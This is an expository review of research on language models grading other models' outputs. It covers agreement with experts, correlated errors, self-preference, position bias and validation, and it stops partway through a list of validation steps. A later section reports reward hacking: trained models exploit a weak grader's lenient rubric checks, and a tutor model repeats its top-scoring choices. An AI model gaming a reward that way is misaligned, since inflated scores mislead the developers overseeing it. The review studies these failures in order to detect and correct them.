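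In the study by Li and colleagues, averaging six models' grades on a 0–5 scale gave an agreement with experts of 0.853. The best single model, GPT-4o, reached 0.816, and the six models individually averaged about 0.73. A panel is therefore a good precaution for a developer who doesn't know which model is best, but it adds little for one who does. In the study of doctors' own questions, the jury even did worse than two of its three members.

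### Rubrics or pairwise comparisons?

Many evaluators prefer pairwise comparisons to rubrics. Critics of rubrics say that they fix in advance what counts as good, so the grader will miss any error that nobody anticipated.

Bai and colleagues cite research showing that people add, split and revise their criteria as they read more outputs, as one dietitian did in the nutrition study. A list of criteria written before reading the outputs is therefore likely to be incomplete.

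In *ClinConsensus*, physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians scored them. The answers met only 34% of the criteria. In the test of the graders, physicians found that the 11 chatbots' answers met 51% to 54%. The two sets of cases differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and the chatbots may have given better advice. But a list of 30 criteria also favours an answer that mentions everything over one that concentrates on what matters most, and a physician who compared the two side by side might well choose the shorter one.

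Defenders of rubrics say they make grading more consistent. Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree with Google's earlier method in 19 settings, varying the model, the prompt, the type of question and the amount of randomness, and RubricsTree gave more stable scores in all of them. Pairwise verdicts can be unstable. Li and colleagues cite *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), in which leading models had inconsistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases. For instance, a grader might prefer answer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

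Neither argument shows which method agrees more with experts. A grader can be consistent and still be wrong, and the earlier Google method wasn't pairwise, so RubricsTree's advantage over it isn't evidence for or against pairwise comparison.

Results from expert fields suggest, if anything, that grading with a rubric is more accurate than pairwise comparison, although some advocates claim the reverse. In *PRBench* and HealthBench, GPT-4.1 with a rubric agreed with experts about as well as a second expert did. In *GDPval* and the dietetics and mental health study, pairwise graders agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

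This comparison is unfair to the pairwise graders because their task was harder. They had to decide what matters in an answer, while the people who wrote the rubric had already decided that for the other graders. High agreement on individual criteria also doesn't guarantee that a grader will pick the better answer. Suppose one answer truly meets two more of 30 equally weighted criteria than another, and the grader has an independent 12% chance of getting each verdict wrong. It will score the worse answer higher about 21% of the time and call a tie about 13% of the time.

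None of these studies graded the same outputs both by direct comparison and by scoring against criteria. To find out which method agrees better with experts, researchers would have experts choose the better of two answers without a rubric. One model grader would then make the same choice directly, and another would score both answers against criteria and pick the one with the higher total.

For now, the choice between pairwise comparison and grading against criteria depends on the decision. In the Polish law exam, GPT-4o would have looked like an adequate pairwise grader, yet it passed three failing scripts. Pairwise comparison is reasonable for choosing between two versions of a chatbot. A hospital deciding whether a reply is safe enough to send needs criteria. It also needs a clinician to read some of the replies without them, to find errors the criteria leave out.

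### How strong is the evidence for each condition?

The table ranks the conditions by the strength of the evidence that they raise agreement with experts. Criteria rank above training because several studies support them, although the training study is the cleaner experiment.

| Condition | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Yes-or-no criteria from experts | Large gain in RubricsTree, and higher agreement in the study that Metwally and McDuff describe | The experts' own task seems to have changed along with the grader's |
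| 2. Training on expert verdicts | Macro-F1 rose from 0.777 to 0.826 in the same model | One study, probably with the same cases in training and testing |
| 3. A stronger model | Agreement from 0.596 to 0.816 across six models with the same instructions | The human raters were students, and the advantage seems to shrink when there are detailed criteria |
| 4. A panel of models | 0.853, against 0.816 for the best member | Student raters again, and a medical jury did worse than two of its members |
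| 5. A 0–5 scale | 0.853, against 0.805 for 0–10 | The difference is within the range that randomness can produce |
| 6. Worked examples | Tests in JUDGE-BENCH and on human rights judgments | No consistent benefit |

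## Can a model grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself?

When experts write criteria or a reference answer, they supply knowledge the grader may not have. Without that help, the grader has to rely on its training to find errors in a specialist answer, and it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the chatbot it is grading. Chehbouni and colleagues list expertise as one of four areas where models' limitations cast doubt on their use as evaluators.

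### Is checking easier than producing?

People who think a model can grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself usually argue that a grader only has to recognise a good answer, not produce one. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computation, but it is easy to check them by multiplying them together.

One of the maths questions in MT-Bench asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's reference answer, made a sign error, and concluded that the area is 0 because the three points lie on one line. A grader can reject this without calculating the area, since (0, 0) and (3, 3) are on the line y = x and (−1, 1) isn't. (The area is 3.)

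Here, everything the grader needs is on the page. The same is true of a proof, which a grader can reject after finding one invalid step. It is nearly true of a citation, which a grader with a search tool can look up.

Omissions are much harder for a grader to notice. Suppose a patient who takes simvastatin for high cholesterol asks about a chest infection, and a chatbot recommends the antibiotic clarithromycin at the usual dose. Every sentence in the reply may be accurate, but clarithromycin can raise simvastatin levels enough to damage muscles, so patients shouldn't take the two together. A grader will notice the missing warning only if it has learned about this interaction or checks for one, and nothing in the reply prompts it to check.

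A search tool supplies facts, but the grader still has to decide what to search for. Instructions can partly solve this. If they require the grader to look up a new drug together with each medicine the patient already takes, the grader will run eight searches for a patient on eight medicines, without needing to suspect a particular interaction. But whoever writes the instructions has to know that interactions are worth checking, and these searches wouldn't reveal that a chatbot failed to ask a baby's age.

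### Grading with and without an answer key

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well models grade answers to questions that they get wrong themselves. They took 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected the 15 reference answers that were wrong or inconsistent. They added 160 questions on business and finance, with reference answers by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators, mostly analysts with business or finance degrees, marked each response correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 13% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

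Many of the finance questions require both knowledge and arithmetic. In one, a company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, for $21,000 in total, and has to record the lease in its 2023 accounts. The reference answer uses an exemption that the accounting rules allow for low-value assets. It spreads the cost evenly over the two years, which gives an expense of $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. A grader can easily check the division, but a grader missing the exemption may prefer a response that records the lease as an asset and a debt, as the same rules require for most leases.

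Five of the models then acted as graders. In one test, they had to pick the correct response from a pair in which exactly one was correct. They graded with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the correct human-written reference. The table shows their agreement with the annotators (kappa) in that order, using figures from the paper's April 2026 revision.

| Grader | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered incorrectly |
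|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 / 0.88 / 0.91 | −0.08 / −0.08 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.56 |

If the correct response came first in about half of the pairs, a kappa of 0.30 means that GPT-4o chose correctly about 65% of the time on questions it had got wrong. Guessing would give 50%, so checking an answer was somewhat easier than producing one. But 65% is far below the 89% that GPT-4o reached on questions it had got right, and Phi 4 did no better than guessing.

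With a correct reference (the last figure in each row), GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had failed rose to 0.83, which suggests that little of the drop came from those questions being harder to grade. Another possible cause is a grader's preference for its own answers, since some of the pairs contained GPT-4o's own wrong response.

Having a grader compare responses with its own answer helped only when that answer was right. Zheng and colleagues introduced this technique for MT-Bench, where it raised agreement with people overall. On questions GPT-4o had failed, using its own answer lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16, because it was comparing the responses with a mistake. This drop doesn't show up in an overall figure if the grader can answer most of the questions.

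The gap was just as clear when the models graded one response at a time. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

The improvement from a correct reference is probably slightly overstated, for the same reason as the high agreement in RubricsTree. The annotators also had the reference and were told to grade as if it were right.

### A weak grader with a good reference

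Krumdick and colleagues also report that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the annotators better than GPT-4o did when Qwen had the human-written reference and GPT-4o had only its own answer. For single responses, Qwen's kappa was 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it couldn't, while GPT-4o's was 0.52 and 0.13.

Qwen's advantage came almost entirely from the questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer. In the pairwise test, GPT-4o did better on the questions it could answer (0.86, against Qwen's 0.78), although the two figures cover different sets of questions. A developer whose questions are all easy for a strong model may gain little from paying for references. A developer with difficult questions should get more from spending the money on references than on a stronger grader, though GPT-4o with the human-written references did better than either alone.

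References take a long time to write, since each finance question took about an hour to create. But whether a reference is correct seems to matter much more than who wrote it. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were correct. Verifying an answer takes less work than writing one, but this approach only works if some model can produce a correct answer to verify.

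A wrong reference can be worse than none. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied incorrect references, the graders rejected many correct responses. References that belonged to a different question did not have this effect, presumably because they were obviously irrelevant. Graders occasionally identified a reference as wrong and disregarded it, but developers can't count on this. A grader that followed the original MT-Bench reference for the triangle would have marked every response with the correct area as wrong.

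### When the grader and the chatbot make the same mistake

A grader that gets a question wrong can still reject a chatbot's wrong answer if their answers differ. If both make the same mistake, the grader passes the chatbot's answer because it matches its own. Researchers call these shared mistakes correlated errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% for 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options and random choice would give 13%. Pairs of models from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

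Suppose two chatbots each answer 1,000 questions, and a grader misses 10% of their errors on questions the grader can answer and 60% on questions it would also get wrong. The 60% is the Helm average, assuming the grader accepts a wrong answer exactly when it would have given the same one.

| | Errors | On questions the grader also gets wrong | Missed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 100 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
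| Chatbot B | 120 | 60 | 42 | 78 |

For B, the grader misses 36 of the 60 shared errors and 6 of the other 60. B makes more errors than A, but the grader finds fewer in B, so B looks better.

If a developer knew that the grader misses 10% of A's errors and applied the same correction to B, dividing 78 by 0.9 would give about 87 errors, still well below 120. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using questions with known answers to measure the error rates separately for each pair of grader and chatbot. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a statistical correction based on how often a grader approves correct and incorrect answers. One version allows these rates to differ between kinds of output.

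Kim and colleagues found a similar distortion when they used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for grading other models. Each such grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the errors they shared as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. In this simulation, the grader never read an explanation, and a convincing one might have changed some verdicts.

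### Measuring how alike two models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had models grade written answers. They also developed a measure of similarity called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For questions with n options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

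c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both happen to pick the same wrong option. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they actually give the same answer 90% of the time, CAPA is 0.247/0.347, or 0.71. The full version uses the probability a model assigns to each option instead of only its final choice. CAPA depends both on how often two models fail the same questions and on whether they then choose the same wrong option. The 60% from Helm reflects only whether they choose the same wrong option.

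Nine models graded other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between resemblance and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, which suggests that the pattern is not only due to good models resembling each other and deserving their scores. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen was right 41% of the time on the multiple-choice version of the test and Llama 51%.

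This is good evidence that a grader from another company isn't necessarily an independent check. As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that shared errors cause the higher scores, because nobody has made a model less similar to its grader while keeping its ability the same.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but some of their data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Errors in the answer keys may explain some of the trend. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

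Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to grading than a multiple-choice test is. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. That figure is probably too high, because any mistake in a human rating counts as a deviation for both models. At a correlation of 0.65, averaging six graders would leave 71% of a single grader's error variance.

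### Stronger graders, search tools and answers beyond the experts

Krumdick and colleagues tested models from 2024. A current model could probably answer many more of their questions, and should therefore grade the answers better. But the chatbots being graded have also improved, and their remaining errors may be ones the grader shares.

Suppose an older chatbot made 300 errors in 1,000 answers, 100 of them on questions that its grader would also get wrong. If the grader again misses 60% of the errors on those questions and 10% of the rest, it misses 80 errors, or 27%. A newer chatbot makes only 50 errors, but 40 of them are on questions that its newer grader would also get wrong. At the same rates, the newer grader misses 25 errors, or 50%. It misses far fewer errors in total but a larger share of the errors made. These numbers are invented, but they show why a stronger grader isn't automatically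 a safer one. At the frontier, the grader may be no more accurate than the model it grades, and *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that such a grader can at best halve the number of expert labels a developer needs.

Search could narrow the gap where the missing knowledge is a published fact. The annotators in *No Free Labels* could use any outside resource except chatbots, while the graders had only their prompts, so the study probably understates what a grader with a search tool can do. In the Mayo Clinic study, Collaco and colleagues found that a grader with access to a clinical knowledge base agreed closely with physicians, but they did not test it without the knowledge base.

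Some recent benchmarks give the grader the answer. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark answers to business case questions, with a rubric and an example answer based on the instructor's solution. The grader's prompt warns that some of these questions have no objectively correct answer. A grader that accepted only the instructor's view could fail a defensible alternative. For *ProfBench* (2025), experts in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting wrote the criteria, and more than 40 models served as graders. About a third of the criteria check whether a response retrieved the right information. Most of the rest concern reasoning, for which the grader may need more knowledge of its own.

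A model can't grade against a reference answer when experts can't readily produce or verify one. Grading such questions works best when the checking is mechanical. For example, software can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, even if hardly any mathematician could have found the proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. A treatment plan for a rare disease has no equivalent test. A model grader might be right about such a plan when most specialists are wrong, but measuring its agreement with them couldn't show this.

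### Do lay users miss the same errors?

Lay users usually know less than the grader. A patient who asks about an antibiotic is unlikely to know that it interacts with simvastatin. A grader that can't do the accounts for the telephone lease will still do better than most people who would ask a chatbot about it.

But users don't necessarily miss the same errors. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Wenger and Kenett (2025) that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's responses do. Creative tasks are very different from spotting medical errors, but people do have different jobs, illnesses and experiences. One patient, for example, may have had a bad reaction to the same pair of drugs.

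Suppose users report only 20% of errors, regardless of whether the grader would catch them. The grader in the example above does much better, finding 40% of errors even on questions it would get wrong. But users would still report about 8 of the 42 errors by chatbot B that the grader missed. A second model that tends to miss the same errors as the first might find none of them.

That is optimistic, because users and models aren't fully independent either. Models learn from text that people wrote, including popular misconceptions, and Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models both sometimes preferred replies that confirmed a misconception. Still, when a user complains about an answer that the grader passed, an expert should probably read the answer, even if most of these complaints turn out to be about something else.

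## Which biases does a model bring when it grades another model?

A grader can have all the knowledge it needs and still score an answer too high because of its style, its source or its place in the prompt. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging many runs reduces noise, which changes from run to run, but it doesn't reduce bias. Suppose a physician would give the fever reply 4 out of 10, and a grader adds 3 points because the reply is warm and tidy, give or take a random point. The average of a hundred runs will be very close to 7, about 3 points above the physician's score.

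### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of its model family, higher than their quality warrants. A raw win rate isn't enough to detect it, because if a Qwen grader usually picks Qwen's answers, the grader may be biased or the answers may be better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two explanations. They had four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answer 194 prompts. A grader from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts. Each grader was a different model from the one that had answered for its family, so none judged its own answers.

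The table shows each family's support, which is the share of comparisons its answers won, with ties counting as half.

| Family | Support from its own grader | Same grader's average support for the other families | Average support from the other three graders | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
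| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the grader. Qwen's answers scored 7.6 points higher with the Qwen grader than with the others, and Yi's answers got the same 7.6-point lift from the Yi grader. In the first two columns of figures, Qwen looks heavily biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi looks unbiased, because the other graders also gave Qwen's answers high scores and Yi's answers low ones.

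In symbols, a grader's support for a family is

support = 0.5 + b + γ

where b is the family's strength relative to the average and γ is the extra support from that particular grader. With four families, the gap within one grader equals 4/3 × (b + γ), so it mixes strength with favouritism. The lift equals 4/3 × γ, so strength drops out.

The factor of 4/3 also means that the lift slightly overstates the favouritism. A grader that gives its own family extra support must take it from the other three, so each family also loses support from its rivals' graders. The average lift was 6.7 points, but the graders gave their own families 55.1% support on average. A neutral grader would give 50%, so the advantage over a neutral grader is about 5 points.

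A grader might also notice real merits in its relatives' answers that other graders miss. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Adjusting for the human verdicts did not reduce the effect. This check is fairly weak because the two annotators whose verdicts counted agreed on only 266 pairs and were trained in language processing, not in the subjects of the prompts.

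Familiarity may explain part of the graders' preference for answers from other models in their family. A language model can calculate how predictable a text is, and on average the graders assigned each word or word fragment in these answers about twice the probability of one in another family's answers. Adjusting for predictability shrank the preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else about the answers could make them both more predictable and more appealing.

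An advantage of 5 points can easily change a ranking. In the top ten of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard based on a model grader, the median gap between adjacent models was 1.09 points, although its win rates don't measure quite the same thing as the 5-point advantage.

The simplest way to avoid a grader favouring models from its own family is to choose one unrelated to any model in the comparison. When that isn't possible, a panel with one grader from each competing family cancels the bias, provided that all the families favour their own models about equally. The models studied were all from 2024, but GPT-5.5 also favoured its own answers to clinical questions.

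### Do graders favour AI text in general?

Using a grader from a different model family doesn't help if models from every family rate the same kind of text highly. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026) compared a Mayo Clinic care team's replies to 157 questions from prostate cancer patients with replies from a bot based on GPT-4. Clinicians who didn't know the source rated the care team's replies higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's replies higher only for empathy. Hao and colleagues report that four model graders using the same rubric rated the bot's replies higher on all four criteria.

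Hao and colleagues suspect that the models recognise and favour their own writing. However, the method of holding the answers fixed suggests otherwise. Out of 20 points, the bot's lead was 1.87 with GPT-4o as the grader, 1.91 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.93 with Llama 3.1. OpenAI's grader thus favoured the OpenAI-based bot no more than the other two did. (GPT-4's own scores are no help, because the text says it preferred the bot while a figure caption gives the care team the higher score.)

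The graders may all favor the bot's style, or they may all miss the same medical problems. The care team also tended to reply to the most urgent question and ask the patient to phone about the rest. That can be good care, but a grader may judge the reply incomplete. All of these graders are old models, so current ones may give the bot a larger or smaller lead.

### Position

In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. Some reversals are inevitable if the answers are close in quality and the grader is inconsistent. Suppose a grader picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time. It then picks different answers in the two orders with probability

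2p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 50%. Reversals above 50% therefore can't come from this kind of inconsistency alone.

Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts when the two answers switched places, the same rate as a grader that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time. Yi reversed 53.4%, which is also above the 50% maximum expected from inconsistency alone. Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) were below 50%, so their reversals could come from inconsistency, a mild position bias or both.

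MT-Bench's remedy is to grade each pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This doubles the cost, and with a grader like Gemma it leaves a clear verdict on only about a fifth of the pairs. It can also hide other biases, because a tie doesn't count as a win for the grader's own family. Among pairs with the same verdict in both orders, the family lift was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. Awuni and colleagues caution that the higher figure isn't a better estimate, since those pairs came disproportionately from the more consistent graders.

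Position bias is the only bias here that averaging can remove. If each system's answers come first half the time, neither system gains an overall advantage from position, though a real difference between them will look smaller than it is.

### Leniency and compressed scores

A grader that sees only one answer can't be biased by the order of the answers, but it also has nothing to compare that answer with. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate answers to 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. On a ten-point scale, some of the strongest graders gave even the rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8.

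This is better evidence of compression than of leniency. A rejected answer may still deserve a 7, since it was only the worse of two. But if the preferred answer gets a similar score, the grader fails to distinguish them. The table shows how often two of the graders agreed with GPT-4's preferences.

| | Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
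| Preferred answer scored higher | 50.1% | 61.2% | 16.9% | 34.3% |
| Tie | 42.5% | 27.1% | 69.0% | 33.8% |
| Preferred answer scored lower | 7.4% | 11.7% | 14.1% | 31.9% |

A longer scale broke many ties, but not always usefully. Llama's correct verdicts rose by 11.1 points and its wrong ones by 4.3. InternLM's correct verdicts rose by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by 17.8, about what breaking the ties at random would produce.

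The scores also varied between runs. Girrbach and colleagues had each grader score each answer ten times. Even the most consistent graders gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and some only 40–50%.

A better way to break ties is to use the probabilities behind the score. Before a model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number. The probability-weighted score is the average of these numbers:

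S = Σ i × p(i)

Suppose a grader has a 10% chance of giving one answer a 5 and a 40% chance of giving another answer a 5, and otherwise gives each a 4. It will usually write a 4 for both, but the averages weighted by probability are 4.1 and 4.4. Scores taken directly from a model's probabilities raised average accuracy on pairwise benchmarks by up to 5 points. They also don't vary between runs.

The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it doesn't correct leniency. A dangerous reply that would have scored 7 may now score 7.2. Leniency also varies between graders. In the patient-message study, GPT-4o gave the bot's replies an average of 17.70 out of 20, while Gemini gave the same replies 15.05. If the passing mark were 16, the bot's average would pass with GPT-4o and fail with Gemini.

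### Exaggerated differences

A grader can rank two systems correctly and still be wrong about how far apart they are. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) studied software that turns a compiled program back into source code. Its raw output is full of meaningless names such as "param_1", and a language model can rewrite it with descriptive names and comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a human rated 20 pairs of raw and rewritten code from 1 to 5.

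The human and the grader both nearly always rated the rewritten code higher, and their ratings of overall usefulness had a rank correlation of 0.77. But the human's average rose 1.25 points, from 3.00 for raw code to 4.25 for rewritten code, while the grader's rose 3.45 points, from 1.30 to 4.75. The grader's increase was 2.8 times as large, mainly because it rated the raw code as almost worthless.

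A gap like this could badly mislead a developer who is deciding whether the rewriting is worth its cost.

The figure of 2.8 is rough because it comes from a single volunteer with no experience of this kind of work, who gave the same rating only 25% of the time when some of the pairs came up again. It is also the largest of four ratios. For the usefulness of comments, the grader's gap was only 1.1 times larger. The grader and the model that rewrote the code both came from Anthropic, so self-preference may have contributed.

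A larger study found a similar pattern in teaching. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected judgments on 210 pairs of maths tutoring conversations, one with a human tutor and one with an AI tutor. The 35 annotators with teaching experience tended to prefer the AI tutor on engagement, empathy, scaffolding (helping pupils towards an answer without revealing it) and conciseness, though the preference on engagement was not statistically significant. GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama also preferred the AI tutor on all four, but by much larger margins.

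The models and the annotators preferred the same tutor overall but agreed much less about individual conversations. Some of this disagreement is noise, because the annotators also disagreed with one another. Still, a developer who saw only the overall preference would overestimate how similarly the two groups judge.

The graders in Girrbach and colleagues' study compressed scores instead of exaggerating differences, probably because they compared answers that all looked reasonable in isolation, while raw and rewritten code look completely different. A grader may therefore understate differences that an expert would consider large and exaggerate ones that are mainly superficial.

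### When models agree and experts don't

Developers often check one grader against another from a different company. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, shows how this can go wrong. The researchers had a model analyse collections of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy, 758 in all. One version analysed the documents in a single step, while the other followed structured prompts that told it, for instance, to uncover hidden assumptions and look for what was missing.

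Claude Opus 4.6 scored the structured analyses 15.6% to 32.0% higher, depending on the field. GPT-5.2 scored them 9.4% to 25.3% higher, and GLM-5, an open-weight model from a third developer, scored them 7.6% to 26.9% higher. Models from two families also picked the structured analysis 96.2% of the time when they chose the better one without a rubric, so the rubric was not the main reason for the preference.

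Four experts compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Two preferred the simple version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts, one preferred the structured version for its deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The model graders gave the structured version its largest lead on uncovering assumptions, but the experts who preferred the simple version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

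Four people in three fields are too few to show what experts in general prefer. But if experts were nearly as unanimous as the models, a split like this would be very unlikely. The study also had no lay readers, and a newcomer to hand surgery might have found the obvious assumptions useful.

Agreement among models is therefore not evidence that they agree with experts. If graders from three companies all favor explicit structure, their opinions are not independent, and a fourth grader will probably favor it too. Correlated errors have the same effect, although here the models share a preference and not necessarily a gap in knowledge. Detecting that preference requires comparing the models' grades with those of experts.

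### Training against a grader's scores

Developers also train models using a grader's score as the reward. This can teach models to exploit the grader's mistakes, just as training on user feedback taught models to flatter and persuade.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. A grader checked each answer against a rubric and set the reward. The grader was the cheap, fairly weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models also checked the answers but did not influence the training.

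With the weak grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the grader had just begun to count as met. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these judgements near the start of training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required claim without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without making the claim. In the fever case, a grader might accept "young babies need extra care" as advice to seek emergency treatment.

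Using a stronger grader reduced these mistakes but did not fix gaps in the rubric. Strong models preferred the trained model's answers when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original, untrained model's answers when they graded without it. Training had made the answers more complete but, in the graders' view, less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so the model learned to include more.

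*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern and tested a remedy. GPT-4o-mini again supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the stronger grader to check the results. On difficult HealthBench questions, Claude's score for the trained model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a constant bias in either grader could explain a gap between the two scores, but not why one fell while the other rose.

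Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. On science questions, this raised the largest model's average score late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. But without the remedy, the score had peaked at 67.5% earlier in training, so stopping at the peak would have helped more. To find that peak, a developer needs a better check than the grader that sets the reward.

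Scale AI led both of these studies, and they share a source of rubrics and a weak grader, so they aren't independent evidence. Both also used models for their stronger checks, so neither shows what experts would have thought of the trained models' answers.

*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, October 2026), a tutoring experiment, consulted educators. An AI tutor planned five activities for each of 2,000 fictional learners. For each activity, it made five choices, such as how much support to give, from four options each. The metric used fixed tables to score each choice from −1 to +1 for how well it suited the learner, then averaged the learner's 25 scores. No model did the grading, but many rubrics also score each point separately and combine the results.

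The researchers trained a second model to make the choices that scored highest. Thirty-one trained educators rated plans from before and after this correction for the 30 learners whose original plans had scored lowest. The metric rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but the educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

The metric scored each activity separately, as if the learner made no progress. The highest score therefore came from repeating the same best choices in all five activities, and the trained model did this every time. Educators noticed the repetition, which the metric could not penalise.

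Repetition probably doesn't account for the whole drop in ratings. The new plans also had shorter, generic descriptions that hardly mentioned the learner. They came from a different model, and no educator rated that model's plans from before the training. The metric had no significant correlation with the educators' ratings to begin with, so the training didn't spoil a good measure. Those ratings were nearly all 4s and 5s, though, which would have made a correlation hard to detect. Even so, a developer who watched only the metric would have replaced the tutor with one that educators considered worse.

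### Are these faults easier to correct than those of lay raters?

Lay raters have systematic biases too, including rating too generously and favoring confident answers, and collecting more votes doesn't remove them. But a model grader's biases are much easier to measure. A developer can have it grade the same two answers again in the opposite order, with no memory of the first time, or give the same answers to a different grader, as Awuni and colleagues did. These tests are harder to run on user ratings, because a user normally rates a conversation once and no other user has had the same one.

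Averaging helps more with lay raters than with a model grader, because much of the lay raters' error differs from person to person. Averaging ten runs of the same grader reduces only the variation between those runs.

Once a developer has measured a grader's bias, correcting it can be simple. In Asjad's study, the grader's gap in overall usefulness was 2.8 times the human's, so dividing by 2.8 corrects it. But that correction applies only to that grader and that kind of material. It would increase the error on answers like those in Girrbach and colleagues' study, where the grader understates differences.

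Training can also make a correction out of date. In the medical runs with the weak grader, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%, so a correction based on the first figure would have been too small by the end of training. The developer has to measure the bias again after training.

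## How much expert checking does a model grader need?

To know how far to trust a grader, a developer has to compare some of its verdicts with those of experts. A few hundred expert labels are often enough for a useful check, but the developer has to repeat the check as the system changes. The grader's own scores reduce the number of expert labels needed, but by less than one might hope.

### How to validate a grader

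Validation has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs from the task the grader will really do.
2. Have several experts label each output without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's.
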